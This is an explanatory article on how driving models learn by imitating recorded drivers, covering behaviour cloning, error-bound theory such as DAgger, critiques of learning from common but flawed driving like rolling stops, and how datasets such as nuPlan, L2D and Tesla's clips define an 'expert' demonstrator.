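# What counts as an expert driver in the data that teaches cars to drive, and how to judge driving in unexpected events

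## How a car learns to drive from recorded driving

An automated-driving system is software that steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle in place of a person, sometimes with a human supervisor at the wheel and sometimes with nobody in the car. For decades engineers wrote most of this software as explicit rules, such as stopping at a red light or keeping between the lane markings. Many current systems instead use a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. A computer adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to a set of examples. For driving, the examples are recordings of trips driven by a person or by software.

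Researchers usually call the source of these recordings an "expert", whether or not anyone has tested its driving skill. The driving can come from a professional test driver, an ordinary commuter, a computer program or another automated vehicle, and the training procedure is the same for all of them. Here, "demonstrator" means whoever or whatever produced the driving that a model copies, and "expert" is the name that a paper or dataset gives its demonstrator.

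Imitation learning trains a model to act as a demonstrator acted in the same situation. *Sequence of Expert* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the mainstream approach in industry because recordings are plentiful, they need little labelling by hand, and the resulting driving is smoother than driving by written rules.

### One training example

A car with cameras and a recorder keeps a log of what it sensed and did on a real drive. Software splits the log into moments, and each moment becomes one training example with an input and an answer.

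Each training example pairs an input, which describes the situation, with an answer, which is what the demonstrator did next. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of driving models, lists the usual inputs: pictures from perhaps six to eight cameras, the car's own speed and steering angle, and in some systems a route instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection". The answer is often a trajectory, a timed list of the car's positions over the next few seconds, though some models output steering, throttle and brake commands directly. Nobody has to write the answer down, because the car's log already holds the positions.

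The simplest kind of imitation learning is behaviour cloning. Suppose a driver comes up behind a parked van, slows down and moves a metre to the left. The computer feeds the camera pictures, speed and route into the network, which outputs a trajectory of its own. At first this is close to random. The computer measures the gap between the network's path and the driver's path, works out which small changes to the weights would narrow it, makes those changes and goes on to the next example. After millions of rounds the network's path past a parked van resembles the paths that drivers took past parked vans. The gap has a name, the loss, and a common version of it is

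$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\lVert \pi_\theta(s_i)-a_i\right\rVert^2$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation in example $i$, $a_i$ is the demonstrator's recorded action, $\pi_\theta(s_i)$ is the action that the model with weights $\theta$ produces in that situation, and $N$ is the number of examples. The formula squares the difference between the model's action and the demonstrator's, then averages over all the examples. Training looks for the weights that minimize this average. Because the differences are squared, one large miss raises the average more than several small ones with the same total. No term in the formula refers to collisions, traffic law or other people on the road.

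### From ALVINN to the systems of 2026

The first well-known neural network to steer a car learned from computer-generated pictures of roads rather than from a human driver. Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network) in the late 1980s to steer a converted Chevrolet van. His paper *ALVINN* describes a training set of 1,200 pictures, each paired with the curve that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead, calculated from the road's geometry. After training, the network drove a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

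Artificial roads were slow to make, and a network trained only on gentle artificial curves failed on sharp real ones. Pomerleau's follow-up paper of about 1991, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, therefore used a human demonstrator. A person drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for about five minutes while the computer paired each camera image with the direction in which the person was steering. Afterwards the network could drive similar roads at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. The network now learned to match whatever the driver had done instead of a calculated curve. To keep the driver's steering mistakes from accumulating in the training set, Pomerleau's program discarded a few stored examples at random on every training cycle.

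Nvidia, the chip maker, scaled the idea up with a system it later named PilotNet. Its own history, *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), dates the original system to 2015 and 2016. For *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) collected about 72 hours of driving, much of it in New Jersey. They asked their drivers to stay fully attentive but otherwise drive as usual. The network learned only steering, from single images, using the squared-error loss above. Excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another, it steered for about 98% of the time on a typical local drive.

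"End-to-end" in that title means that a single network turns camera images into driving commands, with no hand-written stage in between. Tesla took this step with Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, quoted in Greenspun (2023), Tesla's engineers had run 10 million video frames from customers' cars through a planning network by early 2023. Human graders chose the clips for training, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". The learned system replaced the written rules for city driving in early 2024 and the remaining rules at the end of that September, according to Fortune (2025). Wayve, a British company, set out in 2017 to replace hand-engineered software with end-to-end learning, as its founder Alex Kendall explains in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning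 Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*.

Few of the deployed systems whose makers describe them now rely on imitation alone. Tesla still treats imitation as central. Its *Article 39*, a page on how FSD conflicts with an international regulation for driver assistance, describes a network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans" and learns traffic rules as a by-product. But Tesla's 2026 release notes for version 14.3, published by the news site Electrek, also mention reinforcement learning, in which the model tries actions, mostly in simulation, and receives a numerical reward or penalty for what follows. The copy of the notes in TeslaMagz's *V14.3 (2026.2.9.6) Software Update* includes a change that adds rewards for "better proactive safety" around small animals.

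Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has moved further from relying on human demonstrations. The company explains in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that it once relied heavily on manual driving data, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. A program that Waymo calls the Critic flags poor driving in the driverless logs. Waymo then generates better alternatives for the same moments and trains on them, alongside reinforcement learning in a simulator. The car also has a separate layer that can block a proposed trajectory after checking it against physical limits and traffic laws, among other things, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Waymo cites this layer when arguing against its rivals' approach. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports the company's view that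 growing reliance on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, because even the best models hallucinate and a moving car can't start over after an error. These are Waymo's claims about its own product, and its posts don't break down how much of the driving comes from copying, rewards or the checks.

### Leaving the recordings behind

A behaviour-cloned car's training examples cover the situations that the demonstrator got into, but the car gets into others once it is driving. Researchers call this difference distribution shift. Similarly, someone who has learned the way to the office from the passenger seat may know every turn and still be lost after one missed exit, because the regular driver never missed it.

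The model causes part of the shift itself. It steers slightly wide, so the next camera image is slightly unfamiliar and the next output slightly worse, and the deviations build on one another (the mathematics is covered with the theory). Pomerleau noticed that a driver who keeps neatly to the middle of the road never shows the model how to get back there, so very tidy driving leaves a gap in the training data. He used software to shift each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of a quarter of a metre, and corrected the steering to match. Bojarski and colleagues did much the same with two extra cameras, pairing their images with steering that would return the car to its place within two seconds. They write that without such examples the car slowly drifts off the road. In both cases the engineers calculated the recoveries, which no human driver had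 performed.

Pan, Cheng and colleagues, in *Learning Deep Neural Network Control Policies for Agile Off-Road Autonomous Driving*, compared two ways of collecting training data for a one-fifth-scale rally car on a dirt track in 2017. The demonstrator was a program with better sensors than the learning network had. Networks trained by plain cloning from 6,000 to 12,000 recorded samples completed on average between 51% and 69% of a one-minute run before a crash or a rescue. Networks completed every run when the learner had shared the driving during data collection and the program had supplied the right command for the situations that resulted. The percentages are rough, because each average comes from three trials on one small oval, and cloning from only 3,000 samples also went the full distance, at a lower speed. But both conditions used the same demonstrator and differed in the range of situations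 for which it supplied commands.

The rest of the shift comes from rare events in the world. A long-tail event is a situation so rare that ordinary driving data contain few or no examples of it. Hu and colleagues list fragility in such situations among the basic weaknesses of models that map images straight to actions. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead. The lanes beside it may be clear, so a path past it looks acceptable on geometry alone. Waymo therefore adds a second, slower model, which draws on general knowledge from text and images and can signal that the car should take another route or turn round. Sideways-shifted images don't help here, because shifting an image of an ordinary street doesn't add a burning vehicle to it.

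### Two ways of testing

In open-loop testing, the tester compares the model's trajectory with a reference, usually the demonstrator's, and the model's output has no effect on what happens next. The model is like a learner in the passenger seat who calls out "brake" or "left a little" while the instructor drives and compares each call with what he did himself. In closed-loop testing, the model drives, as if the learner had taken the wheel, and its actions affect what happens next.

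Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank the same planners very differently. Li and colleagues trained several imitation planners on nuPlan, a large benchmark of real driving, and found that those with the best open-loop accuracy were often not the best drivers in closed loop. Two training runs of the same network from different random starting points could reach almost identical open-loop scores, even though one drove noticeably better. The best closed-loop scores often came early in training, before the planners copied the recorded driving most exactly.

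The terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop" have slightly different meanings in different sources. nuPlan has a middle setting in which the model steers its own car while the surrounding traffic replays the log, whatever the car does. nuPlan classes this as "non-reactive" closed-loop, but Waymo calls replayed traffic of this kind "open-loop" and compares it to stepping into a video in which the other cars move but don't react to you.

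### The recorded action as the right answer

Behaviour cloning assumes that the demonstrator's recorded action, $a_i$, is the correct one. The loss falls to zero when the model does exactly what the demonstrator did. If the demonstrator followed the car ahead too closely, a model that leaves more room scores worse. Extra data from shifted images and closed-loop tests address the model's failure to copy the demonstrator, but they don't establish whether the demonstrator drove well.

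The early engineers did not fully trust recorded human driving as a standard. Bojarski and colleagues trained their network to copy human drivers, but when they tested it in simulation, they measured its distance from the centre of the lane. They marked that centre by hand because their drivers did not always keep to it. Tesla's graders and Waymo's Critic also judge driving by standards from outside the recording, and somebody has to decide which driving to reward.

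A strong argument for trusting the recordings is that they capture small trade-offs nobody has managed to write down as rules, such as whether to dodge a puddle by using an empty oncoming lane. Ashok Elluswamy, who heads Tesla's driving software, argues that human data teach a car "values that are aligned with what humans value", in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, which Briefly reposted. This works to the extent that recorded choices reflect what drivers value, but some result from haste, habit or a glance at a phone.

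"Good" driving can mean four things. Driving is skilful when the driver controls the car precisely and reads the road early. It is lawful when it follows the traffic code. It is safe when it leaves little chance of harm, including harm from hazards the driver has not noticed. It is considerate when it gives other people room and time and makes plain what the car is about to do. These qualities go together on most stretches of road, so it is easy to speak of "expert driving" as one thing.

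Skill, legality, safety and consideration can favor different choices at a stop sign on an empty road. A driver who sees that nobody is coming and rolls through smoothly at walking pace may be showing good control and observation, but she is breaking the law in most US states, which require a full stop, according to The Drive. Whether the roll is safe depends on how sure she can be that the road is empty, since a full stop gives her more time to spot a cyclist she missed. Consideration matters little when nobody is there, though a driver close behind may prefer the roll, and a pedestrian just out of sight would prefer the stop.

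In October 2020, Tesla released a "rolling stop" feature that let cars pass through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour if seven conditions were met, including good visibility, low speed limits and no relevant moving cars, cyclists or pedestrians detected nearby. Tesla disabled the feature after meetings with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, although it knew of no crashes or injuries caused by it. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles. According to the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), entering an all-way stop without stopping fully "may increase the risk of collision".

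The second time, the behaviour appeared in a car that had learned from video of human drivers. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*, describes the car slowing at a stop sign and driving over the painted line without halting. Elluswamy, in the passenger seat, remarked that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs in the data Tesla had analysed. Musk said that Tesla had specially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted on it. Elluswamy made his remark on a live stream without defining a stop, and his figure covers busy junctions as well as empty ones. If the figure is even roughly right, though, choosing drivers with clean crash records or smooth control would not have fixed the problem, because nearly all of them roll through stop signs too. Tesla would have had to choose drivers specifically because they stop, and those drivers,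 about one in 200, might not be the best in other respects.

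## What theory says about copying a flawed driver

The mathematical theory of imitation learning mostly concerns how much worse a copy can drive than the driver it copies, and it takes that driver's quality as given. It is therefore of little help with flaws that the car learns accurately from the recordings, such as rolling through stop signs because its demonstrators did.

### An error bound relative to the demonstrator

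The best-known result comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Divide a drive into $T$ steps, for example ten per second, and give each step a cost between 0 (nothing wrong) and 1 (as bad as possible). The cost can stand for danger, law-breaking, discomfort or anything else that someone wants to measure. Write $J(\pi^*)$ for the demonstrator's expected total cost over the drive and $J(\hat\pi)$ for the learner's. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the demonstrator's, measured in situations that the demonstrator got into. Then

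$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of steps, since a learner that slips with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step makes about $T\varepsilon$ slips over the drive. The other comes from how long the effects of a slip can last. A slip may put the car somewhere that no recording covers, and in the worst case every remaining step then has the full cost of 1.

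If, to use invented numbers, a one-minute drive has 600 steps and the learner errs on one step in 10,000, it will make 0.06 errors on average, yet the bound allows an extra cost of 36 out of a possible 600. For a two-minute drive it allows 144, four times as much. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the cost does grow this fast. Ordinary lane-keeping may not be one of them, because a car that has drifted ten centimetres can usually steer back, provided it has learned how. In *Imitation Learning*, geohot (2023), the founder of the driver-assistance company comma.ai, recalls that his first model predicted the steering angle from an image and drove for perhaps ten seconds before accumulated error took it to one side of the lane.

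The theorem doesn't limit the demonstrator's own cost, $J(\pi^*)$, which is on the right-hand side of the inequality. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the learner does what the demonstrator did and has the same cost, so a perfect copy of a driver who tailgates for half the trip will also tailgate for half of it. Because the theorem holds for any cost in the allowed range, it applies to legality, safety and consideration separately. A very close copy of a lawful but inconsiderate driver will therefore be about as lawful and inconsiderate as that driver.

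The guarantee also assumes that the learner drives in the same conditions as the demonstrator. If the recorded drives include no floods, a learner could match the demonstrator perfectly on every recorded road, and the theorem would still put no limit on how badly it might drive in a flooded underpass.

### Asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and his co-authors proposed DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to reduce the $T^2$ term. It starts with a model trained by ordinary behaviour cloning. The model drives, and the expert states what it should have done in each situation it reaches. The computer adds these answers to the original data and trains a new model on everything collected so far. After many rounds, the engineers keep the model that does best on a separate test. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the expert's job as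 deciding whether the learner's action was right and, if it wasn't, supplying a better one.

With enough rounds, the method produces a model for which

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon_N+O(1)$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error rate of the best available model over all the situations collected, and $O(1)$ is an amount that does not grow with the length of the drive. The new quantity, $u$, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately after it. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$.

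Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on two video games. In a kart-racing game, a person demonstrated steering on a floating track that the kart could fall off. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were nearly alike and contained few recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart stopped falling off. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that could calculate the outcome of every move. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles because the program always jumped from some distance away, so the recordings had no examples of Mario right beside one. DAgger added those examples after the learner got stuck. Pan and colleagues used the same idea for their one-fifth-scale rally car.

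It is hard to say who the expert would be in a road emergency. A safety driver can correct a test car, but only after it is in danger. Engineers can instead show people recorded or simulated scenes and ask what the car should do. Few of those people will have driven through a wildfire or an earthquake, so their answers will be guesses, made at a desk with time to think. Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues write in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025) that for safety-critical systems, access to an interactive expert or repeated runs in a simulator is often "prohibitively expensive, if not impossible".

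The bound is also weak in emergencies. Once a car has driven into deep water, even an excellent driver may be unable to get it out, so one wrong action can spoil all the remaining steps. Then $u$ is close to $T$, and the extra cost can again grow with $T^2$. DAgger also requires the learner to reach the relevant situations, and a car practising on ordinary streets will almost never come across a fire.

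The method also ignores how much each mistake matters. It counts one error whether the learner disagrees with the expert about a gentle lane adjustment or about braking for a child. Ross and Bagnell (*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, 2014) acknowledge that earlier interactive methods did not use the cost of actions, and develop a version that does. This version requires someone to supply those costs as well as the preferred action.

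### A revision of the T² result

The $T^2$ bound suggested that plain cloning was bound to do badly on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that this was too pessimistic under certain conditions. They used the logarithmic loss, which penalizes a model according to how little probability it gave to the recorded action. Their result, in terms of reward instead of cost, is that with probability at least $1-\delta$

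$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ is now the expected total reward, $n$ is the number of recorded drives, $R$ is the most reward that one drive can earn and $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models. The number of steps doesn't appear by itself. If a drive can earn up to one point per step, $R$ equals the number of steps, so the gap between learner and demonstrator grows in proportion to the length of the drive and not to its square.

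The proof compares whole drives instead of single steps. The learner and the demonstrator are on the same drive until they first disagree. So the chance that the learner ever departs from the demonstrator equals the chance that it would disagree somewhere along one of the demonstrator's drives, which can be measured from the recordings. The older calculation allowed that chance to grow with every extra step.

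This result assumes that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. It also assumes that the model uses one set of weights throughout the drive, as nearly all do, and can reproduce the demonstrator exactly. Under these conditions, no interactive method such as DAgger can do better in general. Recorded traffic fits these conditions poorly, because different people do different things at the same junction, and a driver may react to a siren that a camera-only model can't hear. Foster and colleagues prove that when the demonstrator's behaviour varies in the same situation, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the drive's length, even with interactive labelling. The extra penalty for long drives can also return if the model can't represent the demonstrator.

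Foster and colleagues' experiments included a walking stick figure, an Atari game and a simple car-racing game. The gap between learner and demonstrator did not grow significantly as the tasks got longer in the first two, and grew only mildly in the racing game. The demonstrators were neural networks, and each learner had the same design as its demonstrator, so exact copying was possible. These results don't remove the problem of copying a flawed driver, because the guarantee is about matching the expert, who is "not assumed to be optimal".

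### Three worked examples

All the numbers in these examples are invented. They show what happens when the training works as intended.

**A stop sign.** Suppose that 80% of recorded drivers roll through at 5 mph and 20% halt. A model trained with squared error looks for the single speed $v$ that minimizes

$$0.8\,(v-5)^2+0.2\,(v-0)^2$$

The predicted speed is the average, 4 mph, although nobody drove at that speed. Its loss is 4, compared with 5 for always rolling at 5 mph and 20 for always halting, the only lawful choice. If only one driver in 200 halts, the figure Elluswamy gave for Tesla's data, the predicted speed rises to just under 5 mph.

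A model trained to maximize likelihood, such as with logarithmic loss, learns the probability of each action instead of an average. If the recorded drivers roll 80% of the time and halt 20%, the model will learn those probabilities. A car that chooses at random according to them will roll four times in five, and a car that always takes the most likely action will roll every time. More recordings from the same drivers will only make the 80% estimate more precise.

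A mattress lies in the middle of a wide, empty road. Half the drivers pass two metres to the left of its centre and half pass two metres to the right. Their average sideways movement is zero, so a model trained on squared error drives straight into the mattress. Its average squared error is 4, whereas a model that always passed safely on the left would score worse, at 8. Every demonstrator drove well, and the collision comes entirely from averaging their paths. A likelihood model can learn that there are two good paths and choose one. That same ability to separate behaviours also makes it reproduce the 80% of drivers who roll through the stop sign.

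**A rare event.** Some hazard occurs once in 10 million miles on average, at random. In 100,000 miles of recordings, the expected number of occurrences is 0.01, and the chance of at least one is

$$1-e^{-0.01}\approx 0.00995$$

or about 1%. A 95% chance of recording it even once would take about 30 million miles. That one recording would show what a single driver did, and the driver would be whoever happened to be there. To compare 100 drivers' responses to the hazard, the engineers would need about a billion miles.

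### What is common and what is correct

Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology, make the most detailed case against relying on imitation. Taken together, their essays argue that a system trained by imitation learns what is common, which is not always correct. It can copy common errors, such as rolling through stop signs, and it learns less about rare situations because common ones crowd them out.

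Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, observe that human drivers sometimes drive while impaired or fail to yield. They argue that society won't tolerate such lapses from a machine. A network can also learn the wrong reason for a correct action. In *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), they give the example of a model that decides whether to stop or go based on the surrounding cars instead of what those cars are responding to. It will match the recordings most of the time but fail when the other drivers are wrong or absent.

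Their example of a rare situation is a motorcyclist who has fallen and is lying in the road. If such scenes make up a fraction $p$ of the data, they contribute only about $p$ to the average loss, so a model could get every one of them wrong and still have an excellent average. The car would also make the same mistake whenever the scene recurred.

A companion essay, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), argues that the difficulty grows faster than the rarity. Over $M$ training examples, the rare scene appears about $pM$ times and pushes the network's weights in a useful direction each time. Ordinary scenes keep pushing the weights too, even after the network has mastered them. A driver could reasonably have done several things, but the recording contains only one, so each example pulls the network slightly towards whatever that driver happened to do. These pulls cancel on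 average but leave random noise of about $\sqrt{M/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the input. For the useful signal to stand out from the noise,

$$M\gtrsim\frac{1}{d\,p^2}$$

A scene ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times as many training examples. The derivation assumes a very small network and an artificial dataset in which 90% of examples are of one type and have answers decided by a coin toss. The essay conjectures, without proof, that larger networks do worse.

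Mobileye has a commercial interest in these arguments. The 2023 essay responds to Tesla's plan for a single end-to-end network by recommending the kind of engineered system with separate parts that Mobileye favours. *Driving The Long Tail* promotes Meteor, the company's in-house tool for finding rare failures. But Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua have long held this position. Their 2016 paper, *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, described cases in which end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples than training in meaningful parts, though driving may not be one of them.

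Engineers don't have to train on raw averages. They can select their recordings, as Tesla does, and add rewards for good driving. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua accept that it helps to search a fleet's data for rare events or to simulate them. By their formula, raising a scene's share of the training data from one in 10 million to one in 1,000 should cut the number of examples needed by a factor of 100 million.

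But selecting a scene doesn't determine what the car should do in it. Meteor's main example involves pedestrians whose legs or heads are hidden from view, and an engineer can check whether a person is standing there. When a car meets a fire, people who agree on what the cameras show can still disagree about whether it should brake, swerve or turn round. Rewards require a similar decision. An example in the 2023 essay is how fast a car should pass parked vehicles on a residential street. Driving slowly protects a child who might run out, but driving too slowly holds up everyone else. Someone has to decide how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk before a computer can score the driving.

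### Weighting, ranking and choosing demonstrations

Researchers have developed formal methods for learning from imperfect demonstrators. Wu and colleagues proposed weighting demonstrations by confidence in 2019. A confidence score is the estimated probability that a piece of behaviour came from a good demonstrator. People score part of the dataset, and the computer uses those scores to estimate the rest. In behaviour cloning, the simplest use of such scores is to multiply each example's loss by a weight $w_i$:

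$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\left\lVert\pi_\theta(s_i)-a_i\right\rVert^2$$

At the invented stop sign, the predicted speed falls from 4 mph to about 1.5 mph if each driver who halts gets a weight of nine and each driver who rolls gets a weight of one. The car would stop only if the rollers had a weight of zero. The people who assign the scores must already have decided that halting is right, and how sure they are of it.

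A method by Brown and colleagues, also from 2019, only requires people to rank demonstrations from worse to better. The computer then looks for a reward function that gives higher totals to the demonstrations ranked higher, and trains a new model to maximize that reward. Since the model isn't trained to copy anyone, it can end up better than the best demonstrator. Suppose that three drivers roll through a stop sign at 8, 5 and 2 mph, and a rater prefers the slower ones. A reward fitted to that ranking might favour 0 mph, even though none of the drivers stopped. It might also favour 0 mph at a green light, if the examples don't make clear why slower was better. Raters have to judge which of two whole drives was better, even when one was safer and the other more considerate. They also can't rank responses to an emergency if nobody recorded any.

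Demonstrations can also be judged by how easy they are to learn from. *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, by Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh, defines a dataset as good if a model trained on it ends up in the same situations as the demonstrator. It identifies two properties that affect this. Action divergence is the difference between the learner's and the demonstrator's actions in the same situation. Transition diversity is the variety of situations that can follow from the same action in the same place, as when a gust of wind or a patch of ice moves a car that was steering straight.

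Divergence early in a task does more damage than divergence near the end, because it affects everything that follows. Belkhale and colleagues show that, over $H$ steps, the gap between the situations that the learner visits and those that the demonstrator visits is at most

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(H-t)\,D_t$$

where $D_t$ is the average action divergence at step $t$. They conclude that demonstrators should act consistently, because a model can't easily match somebody who does something different each time. They also favour demonstrations with some natural disturbance, which spread the data over more situations, until the examples become too thinly spread to learn from.

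Two simulated tasks gave some support to both recommendations. In one, a point had to get round an obstacle that the scripted demonstrators passed on either side. In the other, a robot arm had to fit a square nut onto a peg. Random disturbances from outside generally improved the learned behaviour, though in the nut task only up to a certain level of disturbance. Random variation in the demonstrator's actions was more harmful, especially when there were few recordings. Having many recordings reduced the damage, because variation in both directions tends to average out. More recordings would not remove a habit that most drivers share, such as rolling through stop signs.

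On this account, a consistent demonstrator can teach better than a more skilled one. A very good driver might pass obstacles on either side, depending on cues that the model can't detect, while a mediocre driver who always goes left is easier to copy. The study did not test that trade-off directly, and its human data support skill more than consistency. With 100 demonstrations per group, models trained on the people labelled "better", "okay" and "worse" succeeded at the nut task 36%, 12% and 2% of the time. The measured variability of actions was almost the same in the best and worst groups, but Belkhale and colleagues suspect that their measure missed some of the inconsistency in the worst group, whose members grasped different parts of the nut.

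Their method also assumes that every demonstration was successful. Success is easy to check in the nut and peg tasks, but for a drive, someone must first decide whether arriving without a crash is enough. Consistency isn't enough to decide this, because deleting either the 80% who roll or the 20% who halt would make the data from the invented stop sign perfectly consistent.

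## Whom driving datasets call an expert

The error bounds don't specify the demonstrator's own cost, $J(\pi^*)$, which depends on who drove for the dataset. Publishers often describe the car in more detail than the driver. Yaak's *LeRobot goes to driving school* introduces an open dataset called L2D (Learning to Drive) and compares it with five others. The comparison has columns for the cameras, the car's measured state, the recorded controls, the instructions, the hours and the file size, but none for who was driving.

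In nuPlan, the drivers were people at the wheel of test cars run by Motional, a robotaxi developer, in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. nuPlan's scoring software uses "expert" simply as the name for the path that the recorded car took. Waymo built its Open Motion Dataset for a different job, which is predicting where other road users will go next. It picked out 20-second stretches of city traffic in which road users had to react to one another, so most of the drivers in it are members of the public who happened to be near a Waymo car. Researchers who train driving models on these recordings often call the logged path the expert's path, whoever or whatever produced it. (WOD-E2E, a later Waymo dataset, mixes manual and autonomous driving.)

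The table sets these two beside L2D and the clips that Tesla collects from its customers' cars, the largest commercial collection of the four.

| Collection | Who drove | Basis for selection | Grading | What "expert" rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | People in Motional's test cars | Driving in four cities | No driver grades published | Having driven the recorded car |
| Waymo Open Motion Dataset | Waymo's cars and the traffic around them | Scenes in which road users interact | No driver grades published | Appearing in the log |
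| L2D | Instructors and learners in driving-school cars | Driving schools in 30 German cities | Instructors log learners' mistakes; Yaak describes no grading of instructors | Occupation and hours of teaching |
| Tesla's customer clips | Tesla owners | Situations that the driver handled well, by Tesla's account | Paid labellers grade the clips | A labeller's opinion of the clip |

### Instructors and learners in L2D

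L2D describes its demonstrators most clearly. Yaak, working with the LeRobot robotics team at the AI company Hugging Face, fitted identical sensors to 60 electric Kias that driving schools operate in 30 German cities, and collected data for three years. Six cameras film all around each car. The car's electronics supply its speed, steering angle, turn signals, gear and pedal use, and the published data has ten samples a second. Yaak calls an instructor's driving an "expert policy" and a learner's driving a "student policy", where a policy is a rule for choosing actions.

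The instructors have taught for at least 10,000 hours, and the learners have driven for between 10 and 50 hours. Both groups perform the tasks required for a German licence, such as overtaking, roundabouts and railway crossings, in the same places. In one clip, a learner steers jerkily while trying to keep out of an oncoming truck's lane. Yaak says the instructors' driving has "zero driving mistakes" and treats it as optimal.

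All the checks Yaak describes are on the learners. In Yaak's *A novel test for autonomy* (2023), the instructor sits beside the learner and uses an app to log incidents such as poor lane positioning. If the learner does something unsafe, the instructor brakes or accelerates with a second set of pedals, and the incident counts as severe. Severe incidents make up 38.1% of the reports. For 2021, when the project had one instructor in one city, Yaak reports 893 incidents and 4,839 recorded kilometres, or about one incident every 5.4 kilometres.

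Neither account has anyone sitting beside the instructor with an app. "Zero driving mistakes" therefore seems to follow from the instructor's job and not from a review of the recordings, although Yaak may have made checks that it doesn't describe. A review would have to be large to support the claim. Suppose that someone watched 300 instructor drives, chosen at random, and found nothing wrong. If 1% of all the drives contained a mistake, the chance of such a clean result would be

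$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.05$$

so the reviewer could say with about 95% confidence that fewer than one drive in 100 has a mistake. That would be a good record, but it isn't zero, and it would depend on what the reviewer counted as a mistake.

An instructor's licence doesn't settle the matter either. To get one in Germany, a candidate has to pass a driving test, examinations in subjects such as traffic law and vehicle technology, and test lessons in front of examiners. The licence certifies that the holder once drove to the examiners' standard and can teach the material. It doesn't certify how the holder drives years later on the way home from work, or that the holder reacts faster than anyone else when a child runs out. Nor can examiners put a flood or a wildfire on the test route. (Whether driving tests identify safer drivers at all is a question for road-safety research.)

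Instructors also spend most of their teaching hours in the passenger seat, so they get less practice at driving than at noticing another person's error and acting on it in time. That skill is close to what the expert does in DAgger. When an instructor uses the second set of pedals to brake for a learner who has missed a yield sign, the log records, as in DAgger, a situation the instructor would probably never have got into and an experienced person's way out of it. L2D labels such a moment "student" because the learner was in the driver's seat, so a researcher who discards the learners' drives to keep the data clean would also discard many of the recoveries.

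L2D's text labels need similar care because Yaak gives every episode the same basic task, "Follow the waypoints adhering to driving rules and regulations", even when a learner breaks the rules. A model trained on all the episodes without the group labels would learn that failing to yield can count as following this instruction. Yaak planned to add, in later releases, written explanations of the learners' mistakes, which should help.

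L2D allows a fairer comparison of demonstrators than most collections because the cars, sensors, towns and tasks are the same for both groups. A researcher could train one model on each group and see how much the difference matters. The comparison would mostly concern ordinary driving, although Yaak says the dataset includes construction zones and traffic lights that aren't working. The instructors repeatedly recorded their own driving on the routes where they normally give lessons, to capture different seasons and times of day. They knew these roads well, so they were somewhat less likely to be surprised.

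### Tesla's customers and their graders

When Musk presented new features of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in October 2015, he said that each driver who used it became an "expert trainer for how the autopilot should work" (Fortune, 2015). By that definition, any Tesla driver who switched Autopilot on counted as an expert.

By early 2023 Tesla was, by its own account, selecting its customers' driving for quality before training on it. In the passages from Isaacson's biography that Greenspun quotes, the Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff says that a network trained on customers wouldn't drive like an average customer, because "we only use data from humans when they handled a situation well". Labellers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, watched the clips and graded them against Musk's standard of the five-star Uber driver. The team found that the network did not work well until it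 had trained on at least a million clips and became really good after about a million and a half. These claims come from Tesla's staff through a biographer, and they don't include the grading instructions or any measure of how often two labellers agreed.

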